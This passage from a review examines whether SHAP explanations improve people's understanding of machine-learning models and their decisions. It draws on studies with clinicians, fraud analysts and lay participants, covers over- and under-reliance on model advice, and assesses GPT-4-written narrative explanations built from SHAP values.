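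The false charts in Kaur's survey were also relatively easy to doubt, because they put unimportant features at the top. A false chart that looks sensible would be a harder test. Jalali and colleagues summarise earlier experiments in which manipulated explanations raised people's trust in biased models, while explanations that conflicted with their own reasoning led to mistrust. A doctor might therefore give a false chart that shows age and blood pressure as important a higher rating than a more informative, true chart showing that the network relied on the make of the scanner.

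### When a rating is worth relying on

Ratings work best for comparing displays that differ greatly in how much they explain or how easy they are to read. People rated a network without SHAP below one with SHAP, and they learned less from the network without it. They were also less confident with SHAP than with an interpretable model, which they read more accurately. A hospital that sees a large gap in ratings between two displays can reasonably expect the higher-rated one to be easier to read. If the gap is small, it should test how well its doctors understand each display. For example, people rated the forest above the tree but did about equally well with both.

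A user's rating is more reliable for things the chart shows directly, such as which feature counted most. It is unreliable for anything the user has to work out, such as how to change the outcome or what the model will do with the next case. Doctors and loan applicants are most likely to need to work out these things, but a general question about whether the explanation is clear does not distinguish this ability from being able to read the chart.

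A rating given after a first look mostly reflects how familiar and complete the chart seems. Ratings are more informative once people have used the chart and learned how well they did. Writing an explanation was enough to make some of Chromik's participants reconsider, but most of those working alone did so only when they saw their mistakes.

During training, a hospital could show a doctor the SHAP chart for a patient, ask her to write down what the network would predict if the patient's blood pressure were lower, and then run the network with the lower reading to check her answer. After ten patients, she would have a much better basis for rating her own understanding. The ten should include some patients for whom the network's prediction is wrong, because a doctor could predict the network's correct answers from medical knowledge alone.

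## Whether SHAP improves decisions and reliance

A doctor can misread a SHAP chart and still make a better decision because of it, for instance if it draws her attention to a blood test she had overlooked. To find out whether SHAP improves decisions, researchers have to compare the decisions people make with and without it.

### How much an explanation adds to a prediction

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 33 studies from 27 articles. In each study, people classified cases and researchers counted how many they got right. Some had no help, some saw an AI's prediction, and some saw the prediction with an explanation.

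The tasks differed in difficulty, so Haag converted each result into a standardized mean difference. This is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. Suppose doctors working alone classify 70 percent of scans correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A standardized mean difference of 0.5 would mean doctors with help average 75 percent.

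| People with a prediction and an explanation, compared with | Participants | Standardized mean difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with no help | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| People with the prediction alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

For the doctors in the example, 0.52 is a gain of about five percentage points and 0.09 is a gain of less than one. Most of the benefit apparently comes from the prediction. A hospital that compared doctors using a network and SHAP with doctors working alone could see a clear improvement and wrongly credit SHAP for it.

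Even 0.09 may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias by checking, for example, whether the researchers had properly randomised participants and whether they had dropped any afterwards. The benefit over the prediction alone was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.05 in those with a low risk. The last figure was not statistically significant, and its interval (−0.04 to 0.14) is compatible with a small benefit or none, but not with a large one.

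Feature attributions, including SHAP, had an average benefit of 0.11 (0.02 to 0.19) over the prediction alone. The average was 0.07 for explanations based on similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactual explanations, and neither was significant. The three types did not differ significantly from one another, so the results give little reason to prefer attributions. The 0.11 average also includes studies with a higher risk of bias and other attribution methods, such as LIME. Haag did not calculate a separate figure for SHAP.

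The analysis excludes studies in which people had to predict the model's output, so it measures decisions, not understanding of the model. It also leaves out longer-term learning and decision time, so a chart that helped doctors reach the same diagnoses faster would count as having no effect.

### Checking a model's alerts

Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, tested SHAP on a task that resembles fraud control, in which a model raises an alert and a person decides whether it is correct. All participants saw the case and the model's confidence score. The only difference was whether they also saw SHAP explanations.

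In one experiment, 102 undergraduates checked alerts from a random forest that used five features to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They saw each of ten alerts twice, first without SHAP and then with it. They were right 59 percent of the time without SHAP and 61 percent with it. The difference was not significant, and a further test indicated that any real difference was smaller than five percentage points.

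The students also rated their mental effort from 1 to 9 on two other sets of alerts. The averages were 4.81 with SHAP and 4.74 without it, again a negligible difference. However, the researchers excluded two alerts with SHAP that took much less effort than the rest, which may have hidden a small reduction in effort.

Some students may have kept their first answer because they had already given it. A second experiment, with 57 people, mainly graduate and PhD students, avoided this problem by showing each alert only once, with or without SHAP. The random forest used 13 features to predict whether pupils would pass mathematics. SHAP again made no significant difference to accuracy or effort, but the estimate for accuracy was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable benefit or harm. The firmer result comes from the task with only five features, where people needed little help to find the important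 ones. SHAP might help more when there are many features, such as when a doctor reads a record with a hundred entries.

SHAP did change what people thought about. When explaining their decision about one pupil, 11 of the 29 people who saw SHAP mentioned the pupil's absences, compared with 2 of the 20 who didn't. Reflecting on the income task afterwards, groups of students wrote that they took a sensible chart as a sign that the alert was correct, and discounted the confidence score when the chart seemed odd. Weerts and colleagues found that the score still influenced people more than the chart did.

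### Fraud analysts at work

Two experiments with professional fraud analysts came closer to a real high-stakes decision. They used past orders from a large online retailer and its fraud detection model, a random forest. The retailer's system accepts orders with low risk scores and rejects those with high ones, while analysts review most of the orders in between. The same three analysts took part in both experiments, which involved Feedzai, a fraud detection company.

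In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) first gave the analysts only the order data, then added the model's score, and finally added an explanation. Each explanation listed the six features that most influenced the score, in red if they raised the risk of fraud and in green if they lowered it. The explanations came from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, an attribution method for tree models.

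In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison with several changes. They also tested fake explanations, which listed either random features or irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the order's timestamp.

| What the analysts saw | 2021: correct | 2021: seconds per order | 2022: correct | 2022: seconds per order | 2022: revenue lost |
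|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order data only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 79.2 | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 51.3 | 8.9% |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 67.3 | 9.7% |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 57.7 | 11.6% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 65.6 | 10.0% |
| Data, score and random features | not tested | not tested | 82.7% | 56.3 | 9.0% |
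| Data, score and irrelevant features | not tested | not tested | 81.2% | 62.2 | 9.7% |

In the 2021 experiment, analysts made the correct decision in 62.0 percent of cases with no model, 51.0 percent with the model's score alone, and 59.7 percent with the score and SHAP. On these figures, SHAP made up for most, but not all, of the accuracy lost by showing the score. Jesus and colleagues, who ran the experiment, report that no explanation differed significantly in accuracy from the score alone, although Amarasinghe and colleagues describe it as having found a significant gain from explanations.

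In the 2022 experiment, by contrast, the analysts were right about five percentage points more often with the score and SHAP than with the order data alone, and took 12 seconds less per order. But they were no more accurate than with the score alone, and took 16 seconds longer. The improvement over working without the model therefore came from the score, not from SHAP.

Amarasinghe and colleagues point out the same problem in a 2018 surgery study by Lundberg and others. Five anaesthetists used records of past operations to judge whether patients were at risk of low blood oxygen, and a system with SHAP appeared to help them. But the study compared the system only with the anaesthetists' unaided judgment, so SHAP's own contribution is unknown.

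The two fraud experiments probably disagree partly because they used different shares of fraudulent orders. Jesus and colleagues selected orders so that half were fraudulent, while the actual share among reviewed orders was 15 percent. Analysts used to the lower rate would tend to approve too many orders, and even with the data alone they caught only 36 percent of the fraud. Amarasinghe and colleagues kept the actual rate and used 500 orders for each condition, compared with 200 or 300 in the earlier experiment. They also let analysts pass doubtful orders to a senior colleague, as analysts do at work.

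### Counting errors or counting their cost

When 15 percent of orders are fraudulent, an analyst who approves every order is right 85 percent of the time. That beats every result in the 2022 experiment, although the analyst has caught no fraud. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore also estimated the revenue that the retailer would lose through wrong decisions:

$$\text{share of revenue lost} = \frac{3M + 0.8B}{4L}$$

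Here $M$ is the value of the fraudulent orders the analysts missed, $B$ the value of the legitimate orders they blocked, and $L$ the value of all legitimate orders. A missed fraud costs three times the value of the order, because the retailer loses the goods, pays fees and may attract more fraud. A blocked customer has a 50 percent chance of abandoning the purchase and a 10 percent chance of never returning. Future purchases are worth about three times the order, so blocking a legitimate order costs on average 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times the order's value. The 4 in the denominator is the order itself (1) plus those future purchases (3).

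On a 100-dollar order, missing a fraud costs 300 dollars and blocking an honest customer costs 80. If all orders had the same value, approving every order would lose (3 × 15)/(4 × 85), or about 13 percent of revenue, which is worse than any result in the table. The two measures also conflict for LIME: analysts using it had the highest share of correct decisions but the greatest loss of revenue.

No explanation produced a significant difference from the score alone on either measure. With SHAP, the analysts caught 38 percent of the fraud, compared with 49 percent when they saw only the score. Each condition had only about 75 fraudulent orders, so this gap could be due to chance, but SHAP may also have made the analysts miss more fraud.

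The extra time is better established, though part of it comes from how the researchers measured it. They added ten minutes for each order that an analyst passed to a senior colleague. Analysts did this for 3.2 percent of orders with SHAP and 2.2 percent with the score alone, and that difference accounts for about six of the 16 extra seconds. SHAP was also the first explanation the analysts used, and some checked its entries more carefully than they would have at work. They might have become faster with practice.

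The analysts decided about as well with the fake explanations as with SHAP, so it is hard to argue that the content of SHAP helped. They did notice that something was wrong with the fake explanations, and rated the quality of their information lower. They rated their information as good for 64 percent of orders with SHAP and 54 percent with the score alone, so a manager who relied on these ratings would have concluded that SHAP was worth the extra time.

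A follow-up, *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (Martin, Chen and colleagues, 2023), suggests one reason why a short list of features is of little use here. It compared the explanations with the features that analysts consider important. SHAP matched analysts' views much better for fraudulent orders than for legitimate ones, where analysts consider all the features about equally important. Most of the orders they review are legitimate, and a list of six features cannot show that nothing is wrong with the other features.

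The result may not be limited to fraud. Chen and Talwalkar, who both worked on the 2022 experiment, describe another experiment in which people matched research papers with suitable reviewers. Highlights from popular explanation methods made participants more confident, but their decisions got worse. The participants were stand-ins for the people who normally do this job.

### Following right and wrong advice

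An average score can stay the same while two opposite things happen. People may accept more good advice because of an explanation and also accept more bad advice. For a yes-or-no decision, there are four possibilities:

| | The person follows the model | The person overrides the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| The model is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

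Under-reliance means rejecting a correct prediction, as when a radiologist dismisses a tumour that the network has detected, and over-reliance means accepting an incorrect one. Reducing one can increase the other, and whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the model is right.

Suppose that without SHAP, doctors follow 80 percent of a network's correct predictions and 40 percent of its wrong ones. With SHAP, they trust the network more and follow 90 percent of its correct predictions and 70 percent of its wrong ones.

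| Correct predictions by the network, out of 100 | Correct decisions without SHAP | Correct decisions with SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 72 + 6 = 78 | 81 + 3 = 84 |
| 75 | 60 + 15 = 75 | 67.5 + 7.5 = 75 |
| 60 | 48 + 24 = 72 | 54 + 12 = 66 |

In each sum, the first number counts the correct predictions that the doctors followed and the second counts the wrong ones they overrode. SHAP has the same effect on the doctors in every row, but in an experiment that reported only the total, it would appear helpful, useless or harmful, depending on the network. Even where the total rises to 84, the doctors catch only three of the network's ten errors, half as many as before. If the missed errors are cancers and the rest are needless biopsies, the hospital may be worse off despite the higher total.

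The alert and fraud experiments can't show whether something like this happened. Weerts and colleagues measured accuracy over true and false alerts together. The fraud analysts saw a risk score in the range where the model was uncertain, with no recommendation to approve or reject, so it isn't clear what would have counted as following the model.

Some of the experiments in Haag's analysis do measure reliance on right and wrong advice separately, and their results are mixed. In 2021, Alufaisan and colleagues asked people to predict incomes and whether defendants would reoffend. People followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong, and rule-based explanations did not change this. In a 2023 investment game by Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, people saw a prediction of repayment before deciding whether to lend to borrowers. Adding LIME explanations sometimes made them rely too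 much on wrong predictions, so they did worse than people who saw the prediction alone. An earlier experiment with meals by Buçinca and colleagues also showed that people can prefer an explanation even though they catch fewer errors with it.

### When people give up a correct answer

Someone who agrees with an AI's wrong prediction may have made the same mistake independently, so researchers need to know the person's initial answer to tell whether the advice caused the error. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) counted how often people changed a correct answer to a wrong one after seeing an AI's advice, and how often they changed a wrong answer to a correct one.

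The researchers recruited 200 people online in March 2025 and asked them to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than 15,000 dollars. A random forest gave them advice. It was 98 percent accurate in ordinary tests, but the researchers altered some of the data so that its advice was wrong half the time. They randomly assigned 102 people to see the advice with SHAP explanations and 98 to see the advice alone. Participants did not learn whether their answers were right.

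On average, people gave up 1.0 correct answers and corrected 0.6 wrong ones. This doesn't mean that they found wrong advice more convincing, because they may have had more chances to be misled than to be corrected. If two thirds of their first answers were right, about four of the six pieces of wrong advice could have misled them, and only about two of the six pieces of right advice could have corrected them. They would then have accepted the advice about 25 percent of the time when it could mislead them and 30 percent of the time when it could correct them.

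SHAP itself had little effect on how many correct answers people gave up or how many wrong answers they corrected. The correlations in the paper imply that people with SHAP gave up about 1.1 correct answers each and corrected about 0.64 wrong ones, compared with 0.8 and 0.56 for people without it. With 200 participants, chance could easily produce differences of this size.

Matschak and colleagues nevertheless conclude from participants' views of the AI that explanations can mislead people. SHAP raised participants' ratings of the AI's transparency by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. Participants who found the AI more transparent also considered it more competent and held it more responsible for the result. Those who held these views more strongly gave up more correct answers. A doctor might check a prediction less carefully if its SHAP chart made her feel that the network understood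 the case and would share the blame for a mistake.

However, among people who trusted the AI equally and held it equally responsible, those who found it more transparent gave up fewer correct answers. Supporters of SHAP would hope for this, since someone who can see the reasons for a bad recommendation has a better chance of rejecting it. But the opposite link, through trust and responsibility, was stronger, so people who found the AI more transparent gave up more correct answers overall.

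Random assignment supports only the first step, from SHAP to perceived transparency. Participants rated the AI after finishing all 12 tasks, so those who had often followed its advice may have rated it competent to justify doing so. People who tend to trust technology might also give high ratings and follow bad advice, whether or not they see an explanation.

The stakes were also low, and few real systems are wrong half the time. A doctor who could lose her licence over a mistake might be slower to hand responsibility to a network. But a doctor whose network is right 95 percent of the time has good reason to trust it and gets little practice at noticing its errors.

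## Whether better presentation closes the gap

Most people in these experiments saw SHAP values in a chart, and the chart caused some of their mistakes. Bars that changed scale from one apartment to the next misled participants in the study by Jalali and colleagues. Staff at BMW preferred text to graphics, and some of the lawyers in the study by State and colleagues wanted plain text. If charts are the main problem, people who get the same SHAP values in a better form should understand the model better and make better decisions.

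A new display can also help by adding information that the SHAP values don't contain, such as a medical reason for a prediction. A doctor may find that useful, but it would mean that the SHAP values were inadequate as well as the chart.

### Adding a clinical explanation

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (Hur et al., 2025) tested a display of this kind on 63 surgeons and physicians who had ordered blood products for patients before surgery. For each written case, the doctors made a decision, saw advice from a decision support system, and decided again. The advice came alone, with SHAP, or with SHAP and an explanation in clinical terms. Each version covered six cases, and the researchers varied the order of the versions. The table shows average scores.

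| Measure | Advice alone | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice, from 0 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Trust, from 8 to 40 | 25.8 | 28.9 | 31.0 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation, from 8 to 40 | 18.6 | 27.0 | 31.9 |
| Usability, from 0 to 100 | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |

SHAP raised all four scores, and the clinical explanation raised them further. Senior doctors changed the most. Their weight of advice was 0.34 with the advice alone, 0.57 with SHAP and 0.73 with the clinical explanation.

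The doctors considered all three versions equally free of unnecessary complexity, so the clinical explanation probably didn't work by making the system simpler. It may instead have given them medical reasons to accept the advice. The experiment didn't test the clinical explanation without the SHAP chart, so it can't show whether the doctors needed the chart as well.

The higher weight of advice is an improvement only if the advice was right. If a surgeon plans to order four units of blood and the system recommends two, she orders three units with a weight of 0.50 and about two and a half with a weight of 0.73. The smaller order is worse for a patient who needs four. To tell whether the explanation improved decisions, researchers would have to compare the final orders with what the patients needed.

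An explanation can improve overall accuracy and still make the system's errors harder to catch. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which radiologists who saw heat maps diagnosed more accurately than those who used a black box. But the radiologists with heat maps overruled the system's wrong outputs less often.

Greater satisfaction didn't always change what doctors did. In the surgical departments, satisfaction rose from 18.0 to 31.0 between the first version and the third, but the weight of advice rose only from 0.48 to 0.58, not a significant change. In the emergency department, satisfaction rose by a similar amount, and the weight of advice rose from 0.43 to 0.83.

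### Turning SHAP values into a story

A hospital would struggle to have a doctor write an explanation for every prediction. *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (Martens, Hinns and colleagues, 2023) uses the language model GPT-4 to write the explanations instead. Its method, SHAPstories, gives GPT-4 a description of the data, the prediction, and a table of each feature's value and SHAP value. GPT-4 must then write a plausible, fluent story of at most eight sentences that covers the features with the largest SHAP values and ends with a summary.

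To test the stories, the researchers asked 68 lay people to imagine working at a bank. A random forest had assessed the creditworthiness of loan applicants. Participants answered four questions using stories and the same four using SHAP plots, each time about a different applicant.

| Task | Correct with a story | Correct with a SHAP plot |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the best one-sentence summary of the reasons | 83.8% | 33.8% |
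| Say how changes in two features would affect the decision | 64.7% | 48.5% |
| Choose the statement that matches the explanation | 67.6% | 61.7% |
| Make a credit decision (share who agreed with the model) | 44.1% | 44.1% |

Only the first two differences were statistically significant. Participants took 10.6 percent longer to answer with the stories, although 72 percent preferred the stories for speed.

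The 50-point gap on the first question is impressive, but the task favored the stories. Each story ended with a summary, so participants could look for the answer that resembled it. With a plot, they had to put the bars into words first. Such a summary is still useful to a loan applicant who wants the main reasons for a refusal, and the result supports the view that charts make SHAP harder to read than it needs to be. A short list of the largest contributions in plain words might have worked as well, but the study didn't test one.

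The second question is different, because a SHAP value doesn't show how the prediction would change if the feature changed. A story written from the same SHAP values adds no information about this beyond what the plot contains. GPT-4 may have filled the gap with general knowledge, such as that larger savings usually make someone a safer borrower. That would help readers predict the output of a sensible model but mislead them about a model that had learned something odd, which is when they most need the explanation.

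For the last question, the researchers compared people's answers with the model's decision, which could be wrong, so the question measured agreement with the model rather than the quality of people's decisions. Stories did not make people more likely to agree with the model.

### Reasons that the SHAP values do not contain

One of the stories is about a pupil who the model predicted would fail mathematics. GPT-4 wrote that the pupil's poor health "could be affecting their ability to focus on academics". A SHAP value can show that health influenced the prediction, but the link with concentration is speculation that GPT-4 added.

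Another story, about a refused loan, wrongly describes the applicant as living in his own house; he rented, according to his application. It also describes savings of less than 100 Deutsche Marks as "significant". Martens and colleagues say they used GPT-4's first response each time rather than picking the best, so a bank using the method the same way could expect some similar errors, though two examples can't show how often they would occur.

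The two kinds of error need different checks. Software could compare every value in a story with the table and would find that "own house" contradicts "rent". It could also check whether the story correctly says which features raised or lowered the score. But software can't check the claim about the pupil's health against the table, because the table contains nothing about concentration. A bank or hospital would have to forbid such reasons or ask an expert to review them. Newer language models may copy facts more reliably than GPT-4 did in 2023, but they may also make an unsupported reason more convincing.

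Readers may not notice either kind of error. In a separate survey, 66 lay people found the stories convincing 93 percent of the time. They saw the features and the story but not the SHAP values, so they could not check the story against them. A group of 36 data scientists did see the SHAP values and found the stories convincing 78 percent of the time. Five of them objected that the stories made assumptions, which one called "postulating beyond the facts".

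Only 39 percent of the data scientists said that the stories made them more confident in their own understanding, but 92 percent thought the stories would do the same for a general audience, which would be less able to spot a mistake.

In *Emotion-Adaptive Large Language Model–Driven Clinical Decision Support*, clinicians also rated explanations as clearer in a system that replaced raw SHAP output with written narratives, scoring it 8.09 compared with 6.39 for the earlier version. The new system also adapted to users' emotions, so the narratives may not account for the whole difference. The paper says the narratives helped clinicians grasp the causal reasoning behind the predictions. But SHAP values show which inputs moved a prediction, and a clinician could easily mistake a fluent account of them for an explanation of what made the patient ill.

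In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 12 cardiologists read heartbeat reports that a language model had written from SHAP values. Eleven agreed that the reports increased their trust, and nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. All 12 read the same reports, and none saw a version without them for comparison. The ratings also don't measure how often the reports departed from the SHAP values.

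Persuasive explanations can also do harm. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a study, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, in which primary care doctors and lay people assessed images with AI advice. Adding an explanation to the advice may have done more harm than good in some situations.

### What clinicians want from the display

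Clinicians can find SHAP hard to use even when a chart has very few bars. *A Clinical Decision Support System for the Prediction of Quality of Life in ALS* (Antoniadi, Galvin and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that predicts whether a patient with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, has a low quality of life. Its boosted-tree model used three features: age at onset, difficulty breathing when lying down, and the main carer's earlier employment. A force plot showed the SHAP values, with written guidance on what the colours and lengths meant.

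The researchers invited all 28 members of a specialist clinic in Dublin to assess the system, and eight replied. Five said the display helped them understand the predictions, three said it increased their trust, and two said it helped them decide what to do. The rest were mostly neutral. One respondent suggested a short narrative about how the three features had influenced the result.

Antoniadi and colleagues then replaced the force plot with a bar chart and added text about each feature's effect on the prediction. They concluded that clinicians may not understand SHAP values well enough without an explanation in words. This is plausible, but they did not test the new version, so it is unclear whether the text solved the problem. A doctor can learn from such text that the carer's employment lowered the predicted risk, but not why employment matters or how to help the patient, unless someone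 adds that information.

A 2026 review, *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, lists several faults that designers can fix more easily. Health professionals preferred simple charts with features ordered by contribution, and wanted to see the patient's results beside the explanation. They also preferred whole-number percentages. Decimals, negative values and figures that didn't add up to 100 percent confused them.

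Some of these wishes conflict with what SHAP measures. Suppose blood pressure raises a patient's predicted risk by 40 percentage points and age lowers it by 10, so the risk is 30 points above average. A designer could convert these into shares of the total movement, 80 percent for blood pressure and 20 percent for age. The figures now add up to 100 and have no minus signs, but the doctor can no longer see that age lowered the risk or how far the risk is from the average.

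Haas, Högemann and Thomas interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany about a prototype that warns doctors when a patient's heart failure is likely to worsen suddenly. A random forest calculated the risk from seven laboratory values. Everyone saw the same patient with three explanations. One was a SHAP bar chart. Another was a table of three counterfactuals, each showing altered laboratory values and the lower risk that would result. The third was an anchor, a rule that states which conditions are enough for the model to give a particular prediction, and it used only two of the seven laboratory values.

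Twelve of the 15 people ranked SHAP first. They liked seeing the main influences at a glance. Ten people thought the anchor was too simple, and one said of it, "I already knew that." *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* also reports a preference for SHAP among ten clinicians, who found it simple, according to Haas, Högemann and Thomas.

In the interviews, participants misread some things that better labels could clarify. Several did not know what a SHAP value was until the interviewers explained it, and six mistook the three counterfactuals for measurements of the patient at different times. Participants also asked for normal ranges on the SHAP chart, which would make it easier to interpret, and for the recent trend in each laboratory value. The trend would be medically useful to the doctor, but it could not explain the model's prediction because the model used only single test results.

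The counterfactuals themselves also had problems. One included a sodium level that a cardiologist considered incompatible with life. He also worried that showing a lower risk at a higher haemoglobin level might lead someone to give an inappropriate transfusion. Software could exclude impossible values, but doctors would still need medical evidence to know whether changing a laboratory value would help the patient.

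Eight participants wanted a combination of explanations. One proposed a layered display in which the SHAP chart appears first and a click opens the counterfactuals. A doctor could use the chart for routine checks and open the counterfactuals when a prediction seemed doubtful or the decision was difficult.

This design would save time, but it depends on doctors recognising a doubtful prediction. Nine participants thought SHAP indicated how accurate or reliable the prediction was, which it does not. Ten said the chart matched their own clinical judgment. A doctor who finds an incorrect prediction convincing because the chart matches their judgment might never open the second layer. The interviews recorded opinions after a short introduction to each method and did not test whether participants could use the display correctly.

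Herm's experiment measured both mental load and performance in 271 prospective physicians, using a COVID-19 case. It compared general types of explanation without focusing on SHAP. The type of explanation strongly affected mental load, task performance and time taken. Explanations of individual predictions did best on mental efficiency, which combines performance and effort. This supports showing a doctor the chart for her patient before an overview of the model.

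### Replacing the attribution or the features

If text is easier to use than charts, putting other kinds of explanation into words should also help. In *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree*, Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues (2023) put both SHAP explanations and decision tree rules into words. The trees predicted coronary heart disease, and 49 people recruited online read the explanations.

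The SHAP version listed the features with positive SHAP values, starting with the largest. Other versions gave the one rule that applied to the patient, or all the tree's high-risk rules, noting which one applied. Participants rated how well they understood the model, then marked the features they thought were important to its predictions.

| Explanation | Rating of understanding, from 0 to 1 | Share of features marked wrongly |
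|---|---|---|
| SHAP list | 0.66 | 12% |
| One rule, smaller tree | 0.71 | 7% |
| One rule, larger tree | 0.67 | 13% |
| All rules, smaller tree | 0.72 | 19% |
| All rules, larger tree | 0.74 | 30% |

The SHAP list and the rule in the second row explained the same tree. The rule did slightly better on both measures, but this is weak evidence for choosing it over SHAP. Neither difference was significant, and participants always saw SHAP first, when they had no practice with the task. The SHAP list also left out the size of each contribution and any feature that lowered the risk.

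The full sets of rules received the highest ratings but led to the most errors. Some of these errors may come from the scoring. For these versions, Sivaprasad and colleagues counted every feature in the tree as important, so someone who marked only the features in the patient's own rule lost points, even if they fully understood the prediction.

Wording caused other errors. The larger trees sometimes produced sentences such as "high risk even if not a heavy smoker". About half or more of the participants then left out the feature after "even if", although the model had used it. A designer could fix this by stating separately which features the model checked and which raised the risk.

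Good wording can't help much if readers don't know what the features are. A patient may understand a sentence about waist size but not one about a liver enzyme. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Explanations*, therefore asked people to rate how well they understood each feature. Before training the model, they took the ten features most useful for prediction and kept the five that people understood best. They compared the results with those of models that used the five most useful features.

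The researchers tried this on telephone customer records, to predict who might leave, and on medical measurements, to identify smokers. Difficulty runs from 1 (easiest to understand) to 5. Accuracy is the share of cases the model classifies correctly in each of the two classes, averaged across both.

| Model and task | Accuracy, most useful features | Accuracy, understandable features | Difficulty, most useful features | Difficulty, understandable features |
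|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, customers | 74.6% | 73.1% | 2.15 | 1.84 |
| Random forest, customers | 75.1% | 75.3% | 2.06 | 1.76 |
| Decision tree, smokers | 76.1% | 75.6% | 2.56 | 2.20 |
| Random forest, smokers | 75.7% | 75.5% | 2.56 | 2.20 |

The largest loss of accuracy was 1.5 percentage points. In the smoking models, waist size, fasting blood sugar and LDL cholesterol replaced triglycerides and two liver enzymes, while age and gender stayed. The loss was small on these two tasks, but it might be larger where an obscure laboratory test is the best sign of a disease.

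The ratings came from 54 people, who were not necessarily the models' likely users, and nobody has tested whether the new explanations help. Some ratings also reflected poor labels. In the medical data, people found hearing in the left ear the hardest feature, probably because they did not know the scale. Explaining the scale would have been simpler than removing the feature. Replacing a liver enzyme with waist size, however, changes the model as well as its presentation. The researchers still used SHAP to explain the resulting models, and a SHAP value for waist size has the same limitations as one for an enzyme.

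### Where presentation stops helping

As a rough rule, a better display can fix misunderstandings that a careful reader could resolve from the SHAP values alone, but not others. For example, many readers find it hard to say which features counted most or to compare two bars on different scales, and the SHAP values contain the answers. Designers can help by using consistent scales, naming the starting value, stating what the units mean and putting the main contributions into words. A short training session can also help.

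For other questions, the reader needs more than the SHAP values. In the earlier example of age and blood pressure, a display with a separate bar for the interaction between the two features would show a doctor how far the predicted risk falls without the blood pressure reading. She couldn't work this out from the two SHAP values alone, however they were worded.

However, 13 features form 78 pairs, before counting larger combinations, so a chart of every interaction would lose the simplicity that cardiologists liked. A designer could show only the largest interactions, or let the doctor rerun the network with a reading removed or lowered.

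Clear language can also make a faulty attribution more convincing. In the earlier urgency score example, SHAP assigned zero to the fracture, even though the fracture alone determined the score. A written explanation that treatment lowered the score and the fracture had no effect would report the SHAP values correctly, but a nurse who read it would check the wrong entry more confidently than if a chart had confused her.

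A display of SHAP values also cannot show how likely a prediction is to be right. A hospital could show beside the chart how often the network had been correct for similar patients, but it would have to calculate that figure from its records of what happened to them.
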